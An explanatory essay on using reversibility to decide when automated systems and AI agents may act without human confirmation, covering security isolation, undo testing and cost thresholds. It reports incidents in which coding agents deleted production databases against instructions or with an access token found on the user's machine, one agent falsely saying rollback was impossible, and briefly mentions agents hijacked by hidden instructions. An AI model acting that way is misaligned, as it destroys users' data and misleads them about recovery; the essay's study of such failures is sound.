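# When Automated Systems May Act Without Human Confirmation: Reversibility as a Criterion

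## What is a reversible action, and what counts as human confirmation?

Automated systems shut down power plants, stop medical pumps and disconnect computers, sometimes immediately and sometimes only after a person agrees. Engineers often choose between the two by asking whether anyone could undo a mistake. If so, the system may act alone; otherwise, it must wait for a person to agree. Under this rule, an action is reversible when someone authorized to remove its effects can do so before they cause lasting harm. An undo button doesn't guarantee this, because the effects may spread beyond what it can reverse or cause lasting harm before anyone presses it.

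### A suspected infection on one laptop

Suppose security software on an office laptop detects a program rewriting files in a way that resembles ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The security software can isolate the laptop from the network, wipe its disk, or alert an analyst and wait for an answer.

The suspicion may be wrong, since a legitimate backup program also rewrites many files quickly. Detecting a danger that isn't there is a false alarm, and failing to detect a real one is a missed detection. Changing how much evidence the software needs reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so tuning alone will not remove both. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns in its 2003 Human Factors Design Standard that a system built to minimise misses above all else will probably produce frequent false alarms. It adds that when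 the danger is rare, most alarms may be false even if the detector is very sensitive.

When the software only sends alerts, a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time. Once the software can act, a false alarm may also trigger an automatic action, called a false action, that disconnects or erases a healthy laptop.

Isolating the laptop is a form of containment, a security response that cuts off a suspected device, account or address without destroying it. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, isolation in Defender for Endpoint, a widely used security product, disconnects the device from the network but keeps its link to the security service, which continues to monitor it. Wiping the disk also stops the attack, but it is not containment because it destroys the data on the machine.

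The harm from a mistaken action depends partly on its blast radius, which is the number and importance of the people, machines or records it can affect. Isolating a laptop by mistake inconveniences its owner, but sending the same command to a file server may stop a whole department's work. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises victims to isolate affected systems immediately and, if several systems or subnetworks seem affected, to take the network offline at the switch. All of these actions disconnect machines, but the consequences of doing so by mistake differ enormously.

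An engineer from the process industries would also ask whether the laptop has a safe state, meaning a condition, often shutdown, in which a machine or plant cannot cause the harm being guarded against. Disconnecting the laptop comes close if the harm is infection of other computers. However, it does not recover files that the ransomware has already encrypted, and it may endanger anyone who depends on the laptop's connection.

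Microsoft described a real case of this kind in August 2026. An employee of QNET, a direct-selling company, had opened a malicious file, and at 09:23:20 two of Defender's detection engines raised alerts within the same second. The software spent 102 seconds correlating the alerts and choosing a response, another 14 starting it and 12 carrying it out. The laptop was off the network 128 seconds after the first detection, without any action by an analyst. Microsoft says it holds such decisions to 99% precision, meaning that 99% of detections are correct. At that rate, about one isolation in a hundred would disconnect a healthy machine. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses.

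### Restoration, compensation and stopping further harm

"Undo" can mean several different things, which database research separates well. A database groups related changes into a transaction, which should take effect completely or not at all. If a transaction fails halfway, the system uses a log to return every value to what it was before. This kind of undo is restoration, which returns the affected system to its recorded earlier state.

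An action becomes difficult to reverse once anyone else has used its result. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier for new stock, and the shop may have put the customer on its mailing list. To restore the earlier state, the shop would have to reverse everything that followed from the sale, directly or indirectly, which database researchers call cascading aborts. Shops instead give a refund or store credit, and decide by policy whether to cancel the supplier's order and whether to keep the customer's address.

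Compensation is a further action, such as a refund, that makes up for an effect without erasing it. Long computing tasks often rely on it. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, with a guarantee that either all of them finish or compensating transactions run to amend the part already done. The scheme is attractive because other work can proceed between the short transactions, but for the same reason the system can no longer simply restore the earlier state.

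Korth and colleagues define exactly when a compensating transaction leaves no trace of the original. Whatever state the database starts in, it must end in the same state as if the original and the compensation had never run, and only the transactions that read the original's results had. This works where the operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. For example, withdrawing $50 after a mistaken $50 deposit leaves the right balance, however many other deposits came in between. But if a loan program read the inflated balance in the meantime and approved a loan, withdrawing the $50 does not cancel the loan. Korth and colleagues therefore require only that compensation lead to a consistent state, which need not be the state that would have existed without the mistake.

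Stopping further harm achieves less than either. At QNET, the malicious file had already run and had begun preparing to survive a restart before the isolation took effect. Isolation undid none of that. The analysts still had a compromised laptop, but it could no longer reach the attacker. CISA's checklist likewise puts containment before rebuilding systems and restoring data from backups.

One weakness of restoration is that the recorded earlier state may itself be bad. CISA warns that ransomware often arrives through other malicious software already on the network, and that victims must find that software before they rebuild from backups, or the compromise may continue.

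### Time, authority and what others did meanwhile

An action's undo window is the time during which someone can still undo it without lasting harm. When a laptop is isolated from the network, the window may last hours if its owner has nothing urgent to do. If the owner has to submit a tender by noon, the window closes at noon, because reconnecting the laptop after that is too late to bid for the contract. When a laptop is wiped, the window varies by file. Files in the last backup may be recoverable for months, but work saved since then is lost immediately.

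Turning the laptop off can permanently erase evidence, even though anyone can turn it on again. A computer's working memory empties when the power goes, and that memory may hold traces of the attack that investigators need. CISA therefore advises powering down only when there is no other way to disconnect the machine.

Someone must also be able to undo the action. Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* documents a command to "Undo isolation of a device", but an isolated device sometimes loses contact with the console that issues the command. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, by the security company Red Canary, explains that someone must then download a release script made for that device, move it to the device by another route, and run it there as an administrator. An employee in a hotel room without administrator rights can't do this. For her, the isolation is irreversible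 until she reaches someone who can, even though the same isolation would take a minute to lift at headquarters.

While the laptop is isolated, colleagues may reassign the employee's work, or a customer may go elsewhere. These are dependents in much the same sense as the supplier's order. Isolation may also alert the attacker, who will still know about the detection after an analyst reconnects the laptop. CISA cautions that intruders may monitor an organisation's communications to learn whether anyone has noticed them. If isolation tips them off, they may move to other machines or release ransomware widely before the network goes down.

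Even a fully reversible action can do harm before it is reversed. On Microsoft's community site, amibarayev (2025) noted in *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* that some critical services often have to keep running on an isolated device, and announced a way to exempt them. The version of isolation that acted at QNET also releases the device automatically, which Microsoft says is meant to prevent prolonged business impact. Such a timer limits the harm from a mistaken isolation, but after a true detection it could reconnect an infected laptop that no analyst has yet examined.

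Waiting for confirmation can also cause irreversible harm. Ransomware groups often copy data out of a network before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, as CISA describes. Backups can restore encrypted files, but nobody can recall a published medical record. If the analyst takes twenty minutes to answer and the data leaves in ten, the delay has allowed a loss that cannot be undone. We should therefore compare what can go wrong if the software acts with what can go wrong if it waits, and consider whether each harm can be reversed.

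### Ten levels of automation

Some arrangements fall between a machine that asks for confirmation and one that acts without it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of them in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. The table below paraphrases the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which the FAA's standard closely restates. The right-hand column, which is not part of the original scale, shows what follows if the person does nothing.

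| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
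| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

Level 5 requires confirmation, which is a person's approval of a specific action before the system carries it out. Level 6 provides a veto window, a period in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. The two may look almost identical on a screen, with the same message and buttons, but they differ when nobody responds. If the alert about the laptop arrives at three in the morning and nobody is awake, a level 5 system leaves the laptop connected and a level 6 system isolates it.

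At level 7, the software acts and then notifies a person. This is the highest level at which reversibility offers dependable protection, because someone has to know about an action while it can still be undone. At levels 8 to 10, the software may isolate a laptop that an administrator could release in a minute but may not hear about until the laptop's owner complains.

The QNET isolation sits at about level 7, since the software acted first and left the analyst a full record. But someone at the company had already chosen to run Defender with automatic disruption switched on. Such a decision creates an action envelope, a bounded set of actions that a responsible person has authorised in advance. This authorisation is not confirmation, because whoever switched the feature on knew nothing about this laptop or this alert. The ten levels do not distinguish a machine acting inside an envelope from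 one acting without anyone's authority. Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously readers had taken the level descriptions.

### Four functions and the criteria for automating them

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine is doing. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different level. On the laptop, the software collects records of what programs are doing, checks whether the pattern looks like an attack, chooses isolation over other responses, and cuts the connection. At QNET it did all four. A more cautious company could leave the first two fully automatic and require an analyst's approval at the third. Once the analyst approved, cutting the connection would still take seconds.

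Parasuraman and colleagues proposed two sets of criteria for choosing the level of automation for each function. The primary criteria concern the people who work with the automation, because it changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A designer considers mental workload, situation awareness (whether people still understand what is going on), complacency (the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right), and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. Software that isolates every suspicious laptop would spare analysts a great deal of work, but after a year it might leave them slower at recognising an attack it missed.

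The model's secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its decisions and actions. Reversibility belongs under consequences, because a wrong action usually does less harm if someone can quickly undo it. These criteria are still important, even though they are secondary. Slides on a NASA training site summarise later research as showing that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails, so the consequences of failure matter more as the level of automation rises.

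The FAA's standard goes further and limits automation according to the possible consequences. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option. This is level 4, one step below confirmation, and it leaves the person to both choose the action and carry it out. The standard also says that automation should not override a user who has no means of overruling it, unless the user has too little time to decide. Suspected ransomware is uncertain and risky, so the first provision would limit automation to a suggestion, but it is also fast, so the second could allow automation to act. Whether isolating a laptop counts as a high-risk action depends on who is using it and how soon someone can release it.

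## How can one test whether an action can be undone?

An engineer who wants software to act alone only when someone can undo its mistakes must decide in advance which actions are reversible. Computer scientists have defined reversibility mathematically. More recently, researchers have begun to test undo commands on real software by comparing the state after the undo with the state before the original action. Some commands restored less than expected, and others destroyed work that people wanted to keep.

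### Getting back to an earlier state

The mathematical definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The program's world is a set of states, and each action moves it from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a, taken in state s, as follows:

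φ(s, a, K) = the highest probability, over all policies, of being in s again within K steps of taking a

If a robot drops a ball and its best strategy has a 70% chance of getting the ball back in place within ten steps, the degree of reversibility for K = 10 is 0.7. With no limit on steps, an action is reversible if the probability of returning to the original state s is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. When chance plays no part, these are the only possible values, because either some sequence of actions leads back to s or none does.

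Calculating this number exactly is usually too hard, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier on recordings of the program's behaviour to guess which of two observations came first. When the classifier is nearly certain, the program treats the change between them as irreversible. For example, a glass is always whole before it is broken, never after, which suggests that breaking it is irreversible. One version of the program rejects any action that looks too hard to reverse and picks another. In simple artificial tasks, this version learned to avoid failure entirely.

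They also prove that the estimate is never less than half the true chance of return under the program's current policy, so a very low estimate guarantees that the program will rarely get back under that policy. The guarantee extends to all policies only if the program occasionally tries every action. Otherwise the classifier can treat a step as irreversible merely because the program never reverses it. If a robot always visits the kitchen before the hall, the recordings look the same as they would if the door locked behind it.

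Later work used and revised this method. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a similar classifier so that a learning program can ask a person for help when it seems to be stuck. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the original method applies one threshold to every situation and compares only events close together in time, so it can miss slow ways to undo an action.

### Which earlier state?

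Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had already examined which state a program should try to preserve. They measure how easily a program in state x can reach state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value, over all policies, of γ^N

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state the program can never reach scores 0. An obvious safety rule is to penalise the program whenever its starting state becomes harder to reach.

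This rule ignores how much damage the program does. Breaking one vase or a hundred makes the starting state unreachable, so both get the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states. Suppose a room holds two vases and we record only whether each is whole or broken, which gives four states. A robot that can't repair vases can reach all four states at first, two after it breaks one vase, and one after it breaks both. If we set γ to 1, the average loss is 2/4 for one broken vase and 3/4 for two. The measure ranks the accidents correctly, but it doesn't account for how much people value each state.

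The starting-state rule also makes the program interfere with other people. In one of the test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so a program that follows the rule takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by having the program compare the present with what would have happened if it had done nothing at its last step, so it receives no penalty when the customer eats.

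That comparison is close to the standard Korth and colleagues set for compensation in databases. Restoring an earlier state meets that standard only if nothing else has changed since.

### What the return trip costs

An action may also be reversible only at a high cost. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give each action a cost and ask whether a program can return to the state it was in before the action within a budget k. An action is weakly reversible within k if every outcome has some route back that costs at most k, even if that route depends on luck, and strongly reversible within k if a plan guarantees the return for at most k.

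Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping program. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible at a cost of 1, because the program can remove the item or, if it sold out in the meantime, search again. After placing an order that has not shipped, the program can cancel it, find the item and put it back in the cart for a total cost of 3. If the item has shipped, returning it costs 10, which brings the total to 12. But the item may keep selling out before the program can add it to the cart, so no budget guarantees that the order can be undone. Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking a person before any action that cannot be undone at an acceptable guaranteed cost.

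Even with costs included, these definitions leave out much of what an engineer needs to know. The designer decides what counts as part of the state, so the calculation reflects that a customer has read a mistaken email only if the designer included what customers know. The formulas also assume that the program is allowed to take the steps that lead back to the old state. A limit of K steps only roughly approximates an undo window, because harm can occur while the old state is still reachable.

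### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) start from what recovery requires in practice. They study AI agents, which act by calling software tools, for example to edit a file or query a database. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to agents, and put each tool into one of five classes.

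| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches a state the user accepts | Ask, or stay within a budget that someone approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
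| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

The policy for R1 corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the budget for R2 is a small action envelope. A person may still order an R4 action, but this does not make it more reversible. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the tool and how difficult rollback is in practice, regardless of who authorised it.

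Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy that someone made beforehand.
2. Whoever took the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the first requirement and fail the other two. Deleting a public post restores the page, but people who read it still know what it said. The second requirement is strict because it rules out recovery that requires calling an administrator. R3 also includes all changes to access or availability, which would cover isolating a computer.

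A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. The registry gives each tool the class of its broadest possible effect, and more specific rules can lower the class for harmless uses. Any tool the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. An operator can also lower a class to R1 by saving the state first, but not for payments or disclosures, which a saved copy cannot undo.

### Trying the undo commands

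Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these claims by letting a tool make a change and then trying to reverse it. In the file experiment, they used four short texts and tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit: restoring the whole saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the edit, and a three-way merge. The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's change. The results were the same for all four texts.

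| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | Agent's edit goes, colleague's stays |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

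Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, so it would have passed a test that checked only for that text. But in both cases where a colleague had made a later edit, restoring the copy erased that edit. The other methods never erased a colleague's edit, although they sometimes left the agent's mistake for a person to resolve. In a fourth situation, the software could not save a copy beforehand, and it did not make the edit.

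Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git, which records successive versions of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database. They ran 16 scenarios with two texts each, then repeated them all with identical results. A commit, which saves a new version in Git, belongs to class R1 in the registry. For an ordinary commit, the documented undo command restored everything they measured. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the same command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way.

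The command did worse when a colleague had made another commit after the agent's. It goes back one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file remained on disk. Checking whether the agent's commit was still the latest, and leaving the decision to a person if it was not, prevented this.

The database gave similar results. If an agent created a table and someone then added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the new row. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery should measure both whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work is still there.

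Saving the old value beforehand let the researchers undo changes to database records, even though the tool that makes these changes is R4. It is R4 because it makes each change final before anyone can issue a rollback command. The researchers could write the old value back as long as the record still held the agent's value, even if someone had since changed a different record. If someone had since changed the same record, the reverse update did nothing and the newer value stayed in place.

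Another experiment tested closing a browser tab that contained an unsent draft. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box, while in Safari the box came back empty. Drafts in a rich-text editor, one with formatting buttons, were lost in all three browsers unless something had saved them. A page that saved the text on the computer after every keystroke recovered it in all three. The researchers operated Safari differently from the others, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Still, an engineer clearly can't determine from the name "close tab" whether the action is reversible.

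### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi ran these experiments on a few artificial files and databases, chosen to probe particular claims. The results show that certain failures happen, but not how common they are. The researchers also made the later edits one at a time, so the experiments don't show what happens if a colleague is typing during the rollback.

The evidence for the labels is weaker. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help, and Sufi was the only reviewer. He rated 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were more cautious for 67 and were less cautious for six. Agreement was good at the two ends of the scale, with 28 of 34 tools matching in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. In R1, the class that matters most for deciding whether software may change things on its own, he agreed with the draft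 on one of 31 tools and rated the other 30 harder to reverse.

Some of these disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to repair it. Tool makers' own labels don't settle whether an action can be undone either. Many tools carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", but when Waghmare and Sufi translated these into the five classes, 118 of 481 tools fell into a different class from the one in the registry. The hints also can't express compensation.

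Finer classes did not reduce interruptions in a test by Waghmare and Sufi, who used recordings of agents at work to count how often different rules would have stopped to ask a person. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times, while a crude rule that asks before any change would have asked 1,895 times. The totals are probably close because, of the 203 tools in the registry that change anything, only 31 are in R1, so a system that acts alone on R0 and R1 gains little over one that only reads. More requests may lead people to check each one less carefully.

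In 29 recorded runs, hidden instructions had hijacked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their system would have asked for confirmation before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the crude rule. Without the assumption that visiting a web page could leak data, their system would also have caught only 18. The evidence therefore supports watching for disclosure, but it does not show that sorting changes by reversibility saves people any work.

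### How many actions are irreversible?

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. By comparison, 21.5% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are R4.

The two figures can both be right, because one counts tool calls and the other counts available tools. Suppose an agent can read files, search them, edit them, run tests and send email. If it makes 200 calls in a day and one of them sends an email, one of its five tools is irreversible but only 0.5% of its calls are. The registry also labels a tool by the worst it can do, whereas Anthropic assessed what each call apparently did. A tool that can run any database command is R4 in the registry even if an agent uses it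 only to correct a spelling mistake.

Anthropic's figure is limited because, for privacy reasons, its staff could not inspect the calls to check Claude's labels. Claude also labeled each call separately, so it could miss a series of individually harmless edits that together overwrote the only good copy. Long jobs with many repeated file edits weigh heavily in the sample. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and programmers usually keep a version history. The share of irreversible calls could be much higher for agents that handle payments or correspondence.

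An engineer can use the share of calls that are irreversible to help predict how often a confirmation rule would interrupt people. At 0.8%, it would interrupt them about once in 125 calls, so a long job may well include an irreversible call. The share of tools shows how many permissions need care when setting up an agent. Neither share measures how much harm a mistake would do, since deleting a company's database and sending an email each count as one call.

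### Wrong beliefs about a deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, despite an instruction to change nothing. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered databases. The rollback also discarded every change made after the chosen checkpoint, the same fault that erased the colleague's edits in the file experiment.

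PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, reported that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in April 2026. The cloud provider, Railway, stored those backups on the same volume, or virtual disk, as the data. The newest other backup Crane could find was three months old.

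Abdelwahab gave Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. It used the token to send a delete command through Railway's API, the interface for other programs. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the API deleted volumes immediately and offered no undo. Another customer had deleted a volume through the API earlier that month. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

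The command also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on the website, so the data seemed to be gone. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and recovered everything within days. It then extended its 48-hour undo window to deletions made through the API.

This rescue misled another customer, docrocket-mad, who asked Railway for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after a command inside the database had deleted its tables. The accepted answer was that Railway could do nothing, because its safeguards covered the deletion of a volume and this volume was intact. The database on it had correctly carried out a command to delete its contents. The customer was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes.

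Lemkin and Crane believed for a while that their data was lost when it was recoverable. docrocket-mad's mistake is more dangerous for automation, because an engineer who believed the same thing might have let an agent delete tables without asking.

### A checklist for engineers

Documentation may not reveal such gaps. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and similar sources on AI agents. It found that 40 clearly explain how agents' access to tools works, but only two clearly explain recovery. An engineer therefore has to run the undo, preferably on a copy of the system, before relying on it.

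1. List everything the action changes, including messages it sends and other programs it sets off. If any of it reaches people outside, treat the action as irreversible.
2. Test the route that the software will really use. An undo button on a website proves nothing about the same command sent through an API.
3. Find the record of the earlier state, and make sure that the action cannot delete it too. Check that recording is already switched on. Railway's documentation warns that its point-in-time restore cannot go back to any moment before the first backup made after a customer enables it.
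4. Ask the person who would be on duty to perform the undo, with their normal permissions and without help.
5. Run the action, undo it and compare the system before and after. Write down what you compared, because an "exact" match covers only that.
6. Do it again, but have a colleague make a change between the action and the undo. Try one change elsewhere in the data and one in the same place. If either disappears, the undo is unsafe on a shared system. It may help to restore a second copy next to the live one, as Railway's point-in-time restore does, and move back only what is missing.
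7. Repeat the test in awkward conditions, such as a half-finished merge, an unsaved draft or a backup that is about to expire.
8. Measure how long the undo takes, and add the time before anyone is likely to notice the mistake. The total must be shorter than the undo window.
9. If the action fails any of these tests, try to redesign it. The software could save the old value first, delay a deletion by 48 hours, or prepare a draft for a person to submit. Then test the new version. Until it passes, require confirmation.
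10. Record the date and the conditions under which the undo worked, and repeat the tests whenever the tool, its permissions or the backup settings change.

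## When is acting better than asking first?

Waiting for confirmation can also do harm, so the choice between acting and asking depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each mistake would be. With rough estimates of these, an engineer can calculate when acting is better than asking.

### Three choices and their costs

For the laptop with suspected ransomware, five quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the danger is real, given all the evidence the software has.
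- L is the loss if the danger is real and nobody does anything.
- F is the cost of a false action.
- d is the share of L that occurs while the software waits for an answer.
- c is the cost of asking, which is mostly the reviewer's time.

Assume for now that the action stops a real attack completely and that the reviewer is always right. If the software acts, the company loses F when the alarm is false and nothing when it is real. If the software asks, the company always pays c, and it also loses dL when the danger is real. The expected costs, meaning the averages over many similar alerts, are:

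| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p)F |
| Ask | pdL + c |
| Do nothing | pL |

Acting is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)F < pdL + c. Collecting the terms that contain p gives F − c < p(F + dL), so the software should act without asking when:

p > (F − c) / (F + dL)

In a hypothetical case, an attack would cost $50,000, 30% of the damage would occur before an analyst answered, and each question to the analyst would cost $20. The 30% would fit an attack that does its damage evenly over an hour and an analyst who answers after 18 minutes. With these figures fixed, the threshold for acting without asking depends on what the software proposes to do.

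| Action | Cost if the alarm is false (F) | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | $200 | 1.2% |
| Wipe the laptop | $20,000 | 57% |
| Isolate a vital server | $100,000 | 87% |

At the 1.2% threshold, isolating without asking would cost about the same as asking first, even though about 83 of every 84 isolations would be mistakes. Those 83 mistakes would cost $16,600 in total. Asking about all 84 alerts would cost $16,680, with $15,000 of damage during the one real attack and $1,680 of analysts' time.

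Asking has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when p > c / ((1 − d)L), a threshold of about 0.06% for all three actions. The software should therefore ignore the laptop alert when p is below 0.06%, ask about isolation when p is between 0.06% and 1.2%, and isolate the laptop when p is above 1.2%.

An engineer shouldn't use the software's overall precision as p, because software with 99% precision may still act on some alerts that are far less certain. The estimate of p must also account for how rare attacks are.

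### What reversibility changes

Reversibility lowers F, the cost of a mistaken isolation, in this calculation. If a mistaken isolation costs $50 an hour and someone lifts it after four hours, F is $200. If nobody lifts it for 40 hours, F rises to $2,000 and the threshold rises to about 12%, even though the command and its undo button are the same in both cases.

A reversible action can still do harm. Isolating a server that a whole department relies on needs stronger evidence than wiping a laptop, even if an administrator could reconnect the server within minutes. Permanently deleting one unwanted advertisement does almost no harm. An engineer therefore can't set the evidence threshold for an action from its reversibility class alone.

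An attack on the server may also do more damage. If it would cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, the threshold for isolating the server falls from 87% to 40%.

Assuming that the action works perfectly makes only a small difference. If isolation prevents only half of the loss still to come, the laptop's threshold rises from 1.2% to 2.3%. Wiping may also destroy useful files when the danger is real. This makes doing nothing more attractive, but it doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because a reviewer who correctly approves the wipe destroys the same files.

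*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) defines expected loss as the product of the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. This separates the accuracy of the system from the safeguards around it. A quick undo could reduce the second or third factor. However, the formula has no separate term for the damage that builds up while a person decides, so it can't by itself show when asking is worse than acting.

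### Act, ask or wait

The idea of one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting comes from a much less dangerous task, scheduling appointments. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

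Horvitz first compared acting with not acting, assigning each a value for when the user wants help and another for when the user doesn't. In the notation used here, the software should act when p > F / (F + L), which is 0.4% for isolating the laptop. He then added the option of asking, which usually annoys a user who doesn't want help less than acting would, but serves a user who does want help less well than acting immediately. Asking is therefore best at intermediate values of p, so the single threshold becomes two, one between not acting and asking and a higher one between asking and acting.

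How much harm a mistake or interruption does also depends on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else and less so on a large screen, while failing to help matters more when the user is in a hurry. Similarly, valuing the interruption from a security alert at $20 may be reasonable when the analyst is having a quiet afternoon but far too low during another attack.

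LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who does this is implicitly assuming certain costs, which we can find by solving the formula for F. With the laptop figures, a company that requires p to be above 90% before isolating a laptop without asking is acting as if a mistaken isolation cost about $135,000. If its managers think that figure is far too high, they should lower the threshold or reconsider the other estimates.

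### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers reject some real dangers and approve some false alarms. Let m be the share of real dangers that the reviewer rejects, and a the share of false alarms that she approves. The expected cost of asking becomes:

p[d + m(1 − d)]L + (1 − p)aF + c

When she rejects a real danger, the company suffers the rest of the loss, and when she approves a false alarm, it pays F.

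Suppose she approves everything, so that m is 0 and a is 1. Asking then costs (1 − p)F + pdL + c, where the first term is the cost of acting without her. Asking is strictly worse because the company suffers just as many false actions, pays for her time, and gives real attacks longer to run. Asking a reviewer who rejects everything is likewise worse than switching the software off.

Most reviewers will fall somewhere between these extremes. The next table compares a perfect reviewer with one who approves half of the false alarms and rejects 10% of the real dangers.

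| Action | Ask a perfect reviewer if p is | Ask the fallible reviewer if p is |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | 0.06% to 1.2% | 0.38% to 0.43% |
| Wipe the laptop | 0.06% to 57% | 24% to 35% |
| Isolate a vital server | 0.06% to 87% | 61% to 73% |

It is hardly ever worth asking the fallible reviewer about laptop isolation. She remains useful for wiping and for the server, but over a much narrower range. An engineer who adds a confirmation step without measuring how well people review may get no protection from it.

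A reviewer also changes how the detector should work. *Systems with Human Monitors* models an automatic detector and the person who checks its alarms as one system, in which both receive noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the detector alone. The analysis shows that this threshold is not the best one when a person checks the alarms, and that the result depends heavily on how that person works.

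In some jobs, either a person or a machine could be assigned to detect failures. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the two by expected value. The comparison requires the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the probability of a failure, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

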